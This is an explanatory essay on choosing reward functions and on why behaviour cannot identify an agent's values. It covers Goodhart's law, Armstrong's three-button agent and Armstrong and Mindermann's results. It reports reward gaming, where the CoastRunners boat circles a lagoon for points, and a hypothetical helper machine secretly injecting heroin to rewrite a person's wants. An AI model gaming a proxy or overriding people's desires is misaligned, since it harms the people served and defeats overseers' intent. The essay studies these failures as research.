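# Choosing a reward function: why observed behaviour cannot settle what an agent values

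## What a reward function is and why someone has to choose it

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each state an agent can be in, or to each action it can take there, to measure how good that state or action is. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, starts from such a rule, so somebody has to provide it. Engineers can write it by hand, or they can have a machine work out what people want from what they do or say, an approach called value learning. Observed behaviour alone never settles the numbers. Several natural reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and machines that optimise different ones may act quite differently.

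### A robot that collects cans

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's 2018 textbook on reinforcement learning, describes a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its *state* is its battery charge, high or low. Its *actions* are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one and, when the battery is low, to return to the charger. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can, and −3 if its battery runs flat during a search and somebody has to rescue it. A *policy* specifies what an agent does in every state, for instance "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low".

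The agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

R₁ is the next reward and γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. The *value of a state* is the total the agent can expect from that state on. Sutton and Barto stress in their opening chapter, *Introduction*, that value and reward can differ. A state that gives little reward now may have a high value because states with higher rewards tend to follow it.

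The textbook leaves some of the robot's figures open, so suppose that a successful search yields two cans on average and waiting yields one. Suppose also that searching on a high battery runs it low half the time, searching on a low battery runs it flat half the time, and γ is 0.9. The best policy is then to search on a high battery and recharge on a low one, even though recharging yields nothing and waiting would yield a can. Under this policy, the high state has a value of about 13.8 and the low state about 12.4. With γ at 0, the robot would count only the next reward, so on a low battery it would wait forever.

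A designer chose the −3 reward for a rescue, judging that a rescue is as bad as three cans are good. If the designer had chosen −0.5, the robot's best policy would be to search for cans at any battery level and rely on office staff to rescue it. Sutton and Barto advise that the reward should convey what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, for example, may find a way to capture them and still lose the game. The advice is sound, but it assumes the designer knows how much the goal is worth relative to everything else. This is easy in chess, where winning is the only goal.

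### What one number per step leaves out

Rewarding an agent with a single number at each step is already a choice. Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of such numbers. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues tested this claim for Markov rewards, which depend only on the present state and action, and found simple tasks that no such reward can express.

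No Markovian reward can express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Any direction is acceptable, so the reward would have to make exactly four policies optimal: always north, always south, always east and always west. But if all four are optimal, every move is optimal at every square, so an agent that goes north from one square and east from the next also collects the maximum reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows more generally that any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies is itself optimal. Similarly, no Markovian reward makes random play the only optimal policy in rock-paper-scissors.

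The grid example can be fixed easily by making the last direction travelled part of the state. But the same problem arose when Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward function to match. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists, provided the designer can list the acceptable policies and knows the environment. Knowing the environment matters because a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single one that works in both.

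Some preferences cannot be represented by a Markov reward function. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws on a theorem by Michael Bowling and colleagues, which shows that a Markov reward can represent a set of preferences only if they obey the four classical axioms of expected utility and a fifth axiom about timing. Anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis on these terms has to give up goals that cannot be compared on a common scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that wishes that extend over time, such as the wish to keep a promise, are hard to capture as a sum of rewards for separate moments unless someone designs the state carefully.

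A reward made of several numbers can express more than a single number can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) showed that such rewards can pick out every set of deterministic policies, degenerate cases aside. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identified a condition under which representing preferences requires two numbers in strict order, with the second mattering only when the first is tied. An example would be a rule that no quantity of cans makes up for any risk of injuring a person, though somebody still has to decide which number comes first.

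### Where the numbers come from

Most practitioners still use a single number as the reward, and a learner can get it in three ways. The first is from a rule that a person writes by hand, as with the can robot. In language-model training, the hand-written rule is often a program that checks the answer to a mathematical problem or runs a piece of code against tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, contrasts this kind of checker, which engineers can trust, with a learned scorer, which they have to watch. But a program can check only some of what people care about. As an everyday example, Abel and colleagues cite the difficulty of setting a meaningful penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

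*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function from behaviour. According to the survey of methods in *RDA* (2026), the classical versions assume that an expert's demonstrations are close to optimal and look for a reward function that would make them so. A popular later version assumes that people choose each option with a probability that rises exponentially with its value, so their mistakes are random and worse mistakes are less likely.

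The third way is to fit the reward to comparisons. People pick the better of two outputs, and engineers train a network, the *reward model*, to give that output the higher score. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the training of reasoning models into the same three categories of checkers, demonstrations and comparisons. Some developers now save human labour by having a vision-language model compare the outputs, but the reward then depends on that model's judgement. *RDA* notes that learned rewards are hard to correct once they go wrong.

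### Proxies and Goodhart's law

However the numbers are chosen, they are usually a *proxy reward*, which the machine optimises in place of what someone wants. (People disagree about whether there is always a true reward behind the proxy.) The best-known failure of a proxy in this field appears in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), where Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more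 than human players.

Economists had met the pattern long before. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone starts to steer by them. In its current, wider form *Goodhart's law* is the observation that optimising a measure tends to separate it from what it was meant to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

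- Regressional: whoever selects for a high score also selects for lucky errors in the score, so the goal comes out lower than the score suggests, and no inexact measure escapes this.
- Extremal: strong optimisation leads into conditions where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds, much as a wind gauge misreads winds beyond its design limit.
- Causal: the intervention itself cuts the link between measure and goal, as when a teacher raises the grades without teaching anything.
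- Adversarial: other agents with goals of their own respond to the measure, like the people in colonial India who (so the story goes) bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

The boat looks most like the extremal case. Among people who play the game as a race, a high score and a finished race plausibly go together, but training pushed the agent outside that range of play. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 paper, shows that the danger is general. Call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the reward it stands for. Over the full range of policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant or both rank all policies alike. The prospects are better when the agent can choose only from a limited set of policies.

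OpenAI's proposed remedies were to learn from human demonstrations, add human feedback, and infer a "common sense" reward from many similar games. Clark and Amodei themselves saw a weakness in the last approach. An agent trained on racing games where leaving the road carries a small penalty might treat it as equally minor in a setting where it does serious harm.

### Two ways for behaviour to leave the reward open

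Demonstrations and feedback would be enough to determine the reward function if only one fit the observed behaviour. Researchers call a reward function *identifiable* when unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. A reward function can be unidentifiable for two separate reasons.

First, a single policy can be optimal for several rewards. Whether the can robot's rescue penalty is 1, 3 or 300, its best policy is to search on a high battery and recharge on a low one, so an observer with a perfect record of the robot's behaviour could not tell which penalty the designer chose. If the charger breaks, the best policy on a low battery is to keep searching and accept the occasional rescue with a penalty of 1, but to wait with a penalty of 3 or 300.

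Some differences of this sort are harmless. Doubling every reward changes nothing that matters because, as Abel and Ho (2026) write in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, the numbers have meaning only through the order of preference they represent. *Potential shaping* is also harmless. A designer assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward at every step. Along any path, all the added terms cancel except the one for the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. Bonuses that do not cancel can change the best policy, as in Abel and Ho's example of a runner training for a marathon who rewards herself for beating yesterday's time. Unless she also penalises herself for slower days, her best plan is to keep slowing down and speeding up for ever. In DeepMind's (2020) interpretation of CoastRunners, the targets were meant as encouragement along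 the way, but the points for them did not cancel, so circling became the optimal policy.

The other reason is that behaviour depends on an agent's competence as well as its reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word *planner* for whatever turns an agent's reward function into its policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, errors and biases. An observer sees only what the planner and reward produce together, and different *planner-reward pairs* can yield the same policy. Suppose the can robot searches when its battery is high and waits when it is low. It may have the original reward and a short-sighted planner that counts only the next step, or a far-sighted planner and a reward that deducts 1 for every trip to the charger. With the figures given earlier, both pairs produce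 exactly this behaviour. Someone who wanted to help the robot would send it to the charger in the first case and leave it alone in the second.

More data helps with the first problem. Armstrong and Mindermann note that watching an optimal agent under every possible set of circumstances (with the charger broken, say) would remove the ambiguity, apart from harmless rescaling. More data need not help with the second problem because, as they prove, any reward function fits the behaviour if the planner is free to vary. An engineer can open up the robot and check how far ahead its program looks. An observer can't do that with a person, and has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*. Such an assumption picks out one reward function among those that fit the same observations, and cannot itself be derived from the observations. "People mostly do what is best for them, apart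 from random slips" is an example, and much of inverse reinforcement learning depends on it.

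## An agent with three buttons and three plausible rewards

An engineer could learn the can robot's goal by reading its program, but Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, devised an example in which reading the program doesn't help. His 2017 post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a world with one agent, H, and three buttons, B(0), B(1) and X. H can press B(0) and B(1), and only an outside observer can press X. H starts by pressing B(0) every turn. If the observer presses X, H switches to B(1), and at the next press of X it switches back. After a large number of turns, H shuts off. That is H's entire program, and Armstrong asks what H values.

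He finds three reward functions natural, each with a story about what X does:

- R(0) gives a point for every press of B(0). H wants to press B(0), and X stops it from doing so, as coercive brain surgery might.
- R(1) gives a point for every press of B(1). H wanted B(1) all along, and X frees it to act accordingly, like a release from annoying social obligations.
- R(2) gives a point for B(0) while the number of presses on X is even (zero included) and a point for B(1) while it is odd. X changes which button gives H pleasure, and H always presses the one it currently enjoys.

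Suppose H runs for 10 turns and the observer presses X once, after turn 4. H presses B(0) four times and B(1) six times, so it scores 4 out of 10 under R(0), 6 under R(1) and 10 under R(2). The score of 10 assumes that R(2) is applied turn by turn. Armstrong writes R(2) as a formula in which the number of presses on X selects either R(0) or R(1). If we applied it only once, at the end of the run, we would count one press, use R(1) for every turn and get 6. The turn-by-turn reading fits Armstrong's description of R(2) as the reward for which H is "always fully rational".

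A score of 4 out of 10 would be evidence against R(0) if H were known to be good at getting what it wants. Nobody knows that, so each reward can be paired with a planner that produces exactly the observed presses. R(2) goes with a fully rational planner. A fully rational planner with R(0) would ignore X and press B(0) ten times, so R(0) needs a planner that picks the best button while the count on X is even, but presses B(1) regardless of the reward while it is odd. R(1) needs a planner that presses B(0) regardless of the reward until someone presses X, and is rational afterwards.

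Even knowing the planner might not be enough to determine H's reward. Armstrong and Mindermann work through a similar case in an appendix and point out that the planner from the surgery story also fits the "twisted" reward, their counterpart of R(2). On that reading, X does force H onto B(1), but H now happens to want B(1).

### What a helper should do about X

Now put X in the hands of a helper who wants H to score as highly as possible over the 10 turns.

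| Reward | No press | Press after turn 4 | Press before turn 1 | What the helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(0) | 10 | 4 | 0 | Prevent the press |
| R(1) | 0 | 6 | 10 | Press at once |
| R(2) | 10 | 10 | 10 | Ignore X |

A helper that gives the three rewards equal weight has no reason to prefer one action over another. H presses exactly one of its two buttons each turn, so its scores under R(0) and R(1) always add up to 10, and its score under R(2) is always 10. The average of the three scores is about 6.7 whatever the helper does. If the helper gives R(0) even slightly more weight than R(1), its best action is to prevent the press, but watching H gives it no reason to weight either reward more.

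The advice to ignore X also depends on both buttons being worth the same under R(2). Suppose B(1) is worth 2 points a press once it becomes the enjoyable button. H behaves as before and is still fully rational, but it scores 10 if nobody presses X, 16 if someone presses X after turn 4 and 20 if someone presses X at the start. The helper should therefore press X at once. If B(1) is worth only half a point, the scores are 10, 7 and 5, and the helper should prevent X from being pressed. H never chooses whether X is pressed, so we can't tell from its behaviour how much B(1) is worth.

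Armstrong gives a human version with unequal payoffs in a follow-up post, *Using the (p,R) model to detect over-writing human values*. A machine can secretly inject someone with heroin. The person chooses more heroin if injected and a feast otherwise. Armstrong scores the pleasure of heroin at 1 and of the feast at 1/3. He also scores "enjoyment", meaning pleasure that common judgement endorses as genuine, at 0 for heroin and 1/2 for the feast.

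If enjoyment is the person's reward, the injection overrides it, and the machine should not inject them (1/2 against 0). The twisted reward counts enjoyment without an injection and pleasure after one. It makes the person fully rational, and the machine should inject them (1 against 1/2). Armstrong adds that one could even model people as opioid maximisers who are irrational because they lack injections, which is the counterpart of R(1). The person's choices are the same under all three readings, so they can't justify rejecting the last two, though most people would do so immediately.

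A machine could inject heroin even if it assigned the twisted reward a low probability. With Armstrong's figures, it would inject only if that probability were above one half, but if the pleasure of heroin were 10 instead of 1, any probability above 5 percent would be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann expect this problem to arise generally when a machine can choose what to make people want, because it can pick a desire that is very easy to satisfy.

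They also try to define overriding, saying that a helper overrides someone's reward when it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour leaves a large shortfall. By this definition, pressing X after turn 4 overrides R(0), because it loses 6 points. But if R(1) is H's reward, leaving X alone loses 10 points and counts as overriding too. In the heroin post, Armstrong acknowledges that he sees no clear line between not forcing people to act against their rewards and making sure that they maximise them. The definition also can't be applied until someone has decided what the reward is.

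### Whether H has a reward at all

Several readers of the 2017 post thought the right answer to Armstrong's question was "none". One gave the example of a retractable pen, which leaves marks on paper until someone presses a button, though nobody wonders what the pen values. Another thought a thermostat was more like a person than H was. A thermostat at least measures something, pushes it towards a target, and has a setting that people can change.

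Armstrong replied to the thermostat objection that H is an example, not a proof. The proof is the general result he published with Mindermann, which covers any policy. He asked the owner of the pen what a thing must be like before it makes sense to ask about its reward. He said that many human values that people haven't examined closely behave like H and its buttons, shifting with circumstances that may or may not have anything to do with value. For example, someone might give to charity only when a collector comes to the door. The collector may be pressuring them, or prompting a generosity they usually fail to act on, or giving may feel better face to face. I think this is the better of his two replies, because it doesn't require H itself to have values.

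The owner of the pen then proposed that a reward function literally applies only to a mechanism that predicts the consequences of its actions and picks the action that maximises some number, as a chess program does. For anything else, a reward is at most a convenient description, just as any solar system can be described as revolving around the Earth if one adds enough epicycles. H doesn't predict consequences, though another machine could do so and press the same buttons. Armstrong said his planned solution used this criterion.

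The criterion gives a clear result for H, but applying it to people requires looking inside them and understanding what is there. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker example. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, which only four tens would beat. Bob bets with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want the money and infer from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he will win. The two rewards are exact opposites, yet either explains the call.

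In one version of Alice's program, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Reading the program would show what she values only if the variables labelled "cards" and "behaviour" really stand for those things. A programmer can usually check this, but a human brain has no such labels to start from.

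Chess programs raise the same difficulty even though they do predict consequences. A reader imagined a tournament in which some programs cared more about keeping their bishops than about winning. Armstrong asked how anyone would distinguish such a program from one that wants to win but overestimates bishops because it was badly programmed. Suppose a program counts a bishop as 10 pawns and a queen as 9, and so refuses to give up a bishop for a queen. The 10 is a reward if the program wants bishops, but if it wants to win, the 10 is the planner's mistaken estimate of how much a bishop contributes to winning. Someone improving the program would leave the number alone in the first case and lower it in the second.

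The reader conceded that any single move could be a blunder, even with checkmate one move away, and suggested assuming only that agents learn. Suppose a toddler chooses between a cupcake and a cricket fifty times, at first eating the cricket and crying, but by the end reliably eating the cupcake and smiling. Under that assumption, the toddler prefers the cupcake. The assumption is sensible and weaker than full rationality, but it is still normative. It gives the wrong answer in the heroin case, where repeated exposure also makes a person choose heroin more reliably, and it can't help with H, which never learns anything.

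When Armstrong reposted the example in 2018, another commenter argued that X's effect on H's evolutionary fitness, which Armstrong had left out, would settle the choice of reward. If H is less fit while it presses B(1), X has damaged it and R(0) is the better choice. If its fitness doesn't change, R(2) is correct. But this argument assumes that an organism wants whatever is good for its fitness, and by that standard contraception would count as an injury. Armstrong and Mindermann reject the assumption for people.

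Someone responding to the repost also asked why these three rewards should count as natural, rather than, say, a constant or the total number of presses on both buttons. Under the total, H scores 10 whatever happens to X. I don't think this hurts Armstrong's case, since adding candidates makes the observer's problem harder. A more promising suggestion was that people, unlike H, can consider a proposed reward function and approve or reject it. Armstrong replied that a few obvious constraints rule out many rewards without leaving a safe or reasonable one, and that he would need to see the constraints spelled out. Approval needs spelling out too, because in the heroin case the person might reject the twisted reward before the injection and endorse it afterwards, and someone has to decide which answer counts.

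There may be nothing more to learn about H that would settle what its reward is. Armstrong's *Learning values, or defining them?* distinguishes questions of fact from questions of definition. Whether a teapot is drifting between the orbits of Earth and Mars has a definite answer, even if nobody ever learns it. Who properly won the 1986 World Cup match between Argentina and England, in which Diego Maradona scored with his hand, depends on whether "won" refers to the official result or to the rules, since everyone already has the relevant facts. H's reward seems to be a question of the second kind, because we already have H's whole program and it rules out none of the three candidates.

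### Changing what the buttons do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a more exact test of whether something is an agent. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe, so it isn't an agent.

Their simplest positive case is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1, and the mouse slips on ice and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time. It gets the cheese 70 percent of the time by heading right and 30 percent by heading left. If the experimenters swap the two probabilities and the mouse can learn of the swap, it will head left. This change in policy shows that it was going right to get the cheese.

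The same experiment works with H's buttons if they are given some effect. Suppose that B(0) lights a blue lamp and B(1) a green one, and that a point goes to the lamp rather than to the press. Now swap the wires and let the agent find out. The three readings, which matched press for press until now, make different predictions:

| Reading | Button before X | Button after X |
|---|---|---|
| R(0): wants blue, and X forces it onto B(1) | B(1) | B(1) |
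| R(1): wants green, but is stuck on B(0) until X | B(0) | B(0) |
| R(2): wants blue before X and green after | B(1) | B(0) |
| H as Armstrong wrote it | B(0) | B(1) |

H doesn't adapt, because its program contains nothing about lamps. By this definition, H is no more an agent than the rock is, and the owner of the pen was right about H.

Kenton and colleagues note that an installed thermostat fails the test by itself, because it will not adapt if someone changes the heater so that it cools the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about such a heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. The same goes for most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which stop adapting when training ends. If somebody designed H for a purpose, one could therefore ask what program they would have written for the swapped lamps. The answer would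 point to one of the first three rows, and the reward would then be the designer's.

People pass the test without any such help. They usually change what they do when they learn that the consequences of their actions have changed, and an experimenter can tell them. When X forces a particular movement, an observer can therefore use a person's response to swapped wires to distinguish surgery from release and from a change of taste. If a surgeon's electrode makes someone's arm press B(1), the arm will go on pressing B(1) even after the wires are swapped.

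With heroin, by contrast, the person adapts both before and after the injection, which is the pattern in the row for R(2). If the feast and the heroin trade places, the uninjected person will walk to wherever the feast now is, and the injected person will walk to the heroin. Yet it is still perfectly plausible that the injection overrode what they cared about. In Armstrong and Mindermann's model of overriding, the victim is fully competent at pursuing the reward that someone else has installed. The causal test therefore settles the case of H but not the human version of the problem. It detects an X that takes away a person's control, but it can't distinguish an X that corrupts their goals from one that innocently changes their tastes. It can't make that distinction for software that changes what its users like, either.

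The result of the test also depends on what the experimenters include in their model. Kenton and colleagues show that if a model leaves out what an agent ultimately cares about, their method will label the causes of that thing as the goals instead. In the lamp experiment, a model without pleasure would make an agent of the R(2) kind seem to have wanted blue and then green. Adding pleasure to the model would show that the agent wanted pleasure all along and that X only changed which lamp produced it.

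The heroin post suggests also checking whether the person's behaviour after the injection would vary with their reward. Someone merely incompetent would act quite differently if they wanted something else, though never very well, whereas someone overridden would take the heroin regardless. Nobody can make this comparison from observation alone, because it requires varying the person's reward while holding their planner fixed, and the observer doesn't know how to separate the two.

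## A person whose irrationality is unknown

Nora drinks coffee every morning and tea every evening. If she does this to wake up in the morning and sleep at night, a helper should leave her habit alone. If she enjoys coffee at any hour but wrongly believes that an evening cup would keep her awake, the helper should bring her coffee in the evening. If she likes tea best but reaches for the coffee machine in the morning because she is half asleep, the helper should bring her tea then.

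Unlike the agent with three buttons, Nora certainly has preferences, and like everyone she makes mistakes. In a paper published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer can infer about such a person's reward function without knowing how rational she is. They proved that her behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. They also concluded, partly by proof and partly by argument, that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help.

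### Every reward fits

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer that lacks only Nora's planner. It knows her environment and her complete policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise, so it would learn nothing new by watching her longer.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is to choose a planner that returns the policy whatever the reward. Nora drinks coffee in the morning and tea in the evening. If her planner produces this behaviour whatever her reward, she could want tea in the morning and coffee in the evening, or seawater at both times, and still behave exactly as she does.

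Suppose a reward function specifies only which of the two drinks is better in the morning and which is better in the evening. Then there are four reward functions and four policies. A planner assigns a policy to each reward function, so there are 4⁴ = 256 planners. Nora's behaviour rules out the 81 planners that never produce it. But for each reward function, exactly 64 planners produce her behaviour, so an observer who initially gave every planner-reward pair equal weight still has no idea which drinks she prefers.

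An observer who uses probabilities hits the same obstacle. To update its beliefs about the reward R after seeing the policy π, it needs the probability of the policy given the reward, which is a sum over planners p:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

It can't compute the sum without P(p), a prior probability for each kind of rationality and irrationality. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's point that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is".

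### What a helper can lose

Not knowing the reward would matter less if a helper could find some cautious course that did tolerably well under all of them. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved that it can't. They studied agents that receive a reward signal which may be wrong in unknown ways. Armstrong and Mindermann carry the result over by treating Nora's policy as a corrupted version of the best one. For any policy π that the helper follows,

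max over R of shortfall(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of shortfall(π′, R)

There is always some reward function under which the helper's loss is at least half the largest loss that any policy could have under any reward function.

The proof takes the reward function with the widest gap between its best possible total, M, and its worst, m, and pairs it with its negative. If the first is the true reward and the helper's policy earns G, its shortfall is M − G. If the negative is the true reward, the best total is −m and the same policy earns −G, so its shortfall is G − m. The two shortfalls add up to M − m whatever the helper does, so at least one is half of that or more.

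Suppose a helper serves Nora's two daily drinks, and each drink is worth between −1 and 1 to her. The largest possible shortfall is 4 points a day, when both drinks it serves are worth −1 and both alternatives are worth 1. By the theorem, no helper can guarantee a shortfall below 2. A helper that tosses a coin for each drink guarantees a shortfall of at most 2. Any fixed rule, including "serve what she drinks already", risks the full 4, so an observer who assumes nothing about Nora's rationality has no safer plan than the coin.

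A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper objected that this part was hardly new, because an unknown planner plays the same role as an unknown corruption of the reward. The reviewer thought the paper should emphasise simplicity instead. The bound is also about the worst case, which includes reward functions that nobody would take seriously, such as a hatred of every drink Nora has ever chosen. Most people would give those very little weight, but they would need a reason to do so, and the obvious candidate is that such explanations are needlessly complicated.

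### Why simpler explanations do not help

Scientists face a similar problem when they fit a curve to a set of measurements, since infinitely many curves fit. They usually choose a simple one, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann use the most general formal measure of simplicity, *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A million repetitions of "ab" have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million random letters have high complexity because the program has to contain them all.

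We can test the razor on Nora by supposing that the false-belief explanation is true. She gets 1 point from coffee and 0 from tea at any hour, and she drinks tea in the evening only because she is wrong about her sleep. We can call this the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit her behaviour equally well, along with a reversed version of the sensible pair. The last column of the table gives the points, out of 2, that Nora would actually get each day if a helper chose her drinks based on each explanation.

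| Explanation | Planner | Reward | Helper serves | Points for Nora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Picks the best drink, but errs in the evening | 1 for coffee, 0 for tea | Coffee, coffee | 2 |
| Wants nothing | Indifferent: same behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything | 0 to 2 |
| Wants whatever she does | Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for morning coffee and evening tea, otherwise 0 | Coffee, tea | 1 |
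| Hates whatever she does | Anti-greedy: picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for morning coffee and evening tea, otherwise 0 | Tea, coffee | 1 |
| Sensible, reversed | The sensible planner with its aim reversed | −1 for coffee, 0 for tea | Tea, tea | 0 |

The reversed planner flips the sign of any reward it receives, then plans sensibly. Given a reward whose sign is already flipped, it behaves as the sensible planner does with the original reward, because the two minus signs cancel. A helper that acted on this explanation would take away Nora's only coffee.

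The degenerate pairs are simple relative to her behaviour. Any program that generates a compatible pair can also generate her policy by running the planner on the reward, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into a degenerate pair. The indifferent planner runs the policy and ignores the reward, while the reward for "whatever she does" returns 1 if an action matches the policy's choice. All three pairs are therefore close to the minimum complexity. The reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one, since they differ by only a couple of minus signs.

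All of this depends on the programming language. Translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed amount to any program's length, but that amount can be enormous, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol 0. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the theorem to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions just described never add more than some small amount c. These conversions are short in ordinary languages. For example, a greedy planner needs little more than a loop over the available actions that keeps the best one so far.

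The paper then proves that, in a reasonable language, the degenerate pairs differ in complexity by at most c from the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, and the sensible pair differs by at most c from its reversal.

### How complex is the sensible explanation?

A pair can be within c of the simplest and still be much less likely. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, so a 20-bit difference makes the shorter explanation about a million times as likely as the longer one. If the sensible pair were the simplest way to generate Nora's behaviour, the degenerate pairs would be longer by those few extra lines, and Occam's razor would correctly favour the sensible pair. The same reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper pointed out that the number of pairs counted as "among the simplest" grows exponentially with c, and asked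 for an upper limit on it. The final version of the paper contains no such limit, only a requirement that c feel "intuitively low enough".

So the degenerate pairs are preferred only if the sensible pair is clearly more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, but they don't expect to prove it, because formally defining "sensible" would come close to solving the whole problem. They support the conjecture with three arguments.

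A sensible account of a person like Nora contains a vast amount of detail about her biases. It has to imply how large her shortfall is in every situation, and why some errors are stronger for one product than for another. In the degenerate pairs this information is trivial, because the shortfall is either zero everywhere or, if she hates whatever she does, one point at every step. But Nora's full policy is also enormously complex, since it covers everything she would ever do, so the detail counts against the sensible pair only if it goes beyond what the policy already contains.

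Someone who knew Nora's whole policy would still have to make many further choices before calling some of her actions mistakes, and people make those choices differently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries where many people break the standard axioms of rational choice. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If a judgement of Nora's rationality depends on the judge's culture and on which arguments the judge has heard, it contains information that isn't in her behaviour.

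Their remaining argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple route from behaviour to preferences without finding one. Economists' theory of revealed preference is explicit enough to program, but it assumes that people are rational. On that assumption, someone who fails to reach an achievable goal must have wanted to fail. They call the unsuccessful search for a simple route indicative but not a proof, since a short program can be very hard to find.

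The shortest program for a person's behaviour could still include something like her desires and her reasoning. The reviewer who had called the assumption unjustified in the submitted draft found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the paper's score, though the explanation was not a proof.

The reversed pair is more troubling than the degenerate ones because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. We can't use the razor to favour the version with fewer minus signs, because which version that is depends on notation. A program that lists what Nora likes and maximises it is about as long as one that lists what she dislikes and minimises it, and an engineer could write a reversed account in either style. If one version is a few bits shorter only because of such a convention, that isn't evidence about whether she enjoys coffee.

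One could object that this reasoning would also make physics impossible. A physicist can describe the universe by its laws and its starting state, or by an empty starting state and a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Both descriptions fit all the data, yet physicists still use simplicity to identify the laws. The choice doesn't affect predictions, just as every row of the table predicts the same drinks. It matters when someone needs only one part of the description. A helper needs the reward separately because it aims to improve on Nora's planner. Physicists need the laws separately to calculate what would have happened from a different start, so the two cases are similar in this respect. But physicists have good reason to think that a few simple laws generate the events they see. It is much less clear that a brain contains a separate reward function that the shortest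 program would identify.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help Occam's razor rule out the degenerate pairs. Penalising running time as well as length would not count against the pair in which Nora wants nothing, because it takes no longer to run than her policy. The greedy pair looks slower, since its planner has to run the whole policy once for every action it considers. But Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that this pair and the remaining degenerate pair also avoid the penalty if the planner can read the reward's source code, since it can then recognise the policy inside and run it just once. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair already has a trivial planner or a trivial reward.

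Another proposal is to require that the planner and the reward be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs but allows mixtures of them, such as one in which Nora wants nothing in the morning and in the evening wants whatever she does.

Yet people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Most of Nora's friends would believe the story about sleep if she complained to them about missing her evening coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that go beyond simplicity. It is still unclear whether engineers can find an assumption weak enough to be safe but strong enough to pick out a reward.

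### Assuming that mistakes are random

The usual choice is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that a person in state s takes action a with a probability that depends on Q(s, a), the total reward she can expect if she takes it and acts optimally from then on:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

The number β measures how rational Nora is. At zero she chooses at random, and the larger it is, the more reliably she picks the best action. Suppose she has tea on nine evenings out of ten and coffee on the tenth. With β at 1, the formula implies that evening tea is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 points, more to her than evening coffee. If coffee is actually worth more to her and she avoids it because of a false belief about sleep, this answer has the wrong sign. Watching her for another year would make the observer more confident in it.

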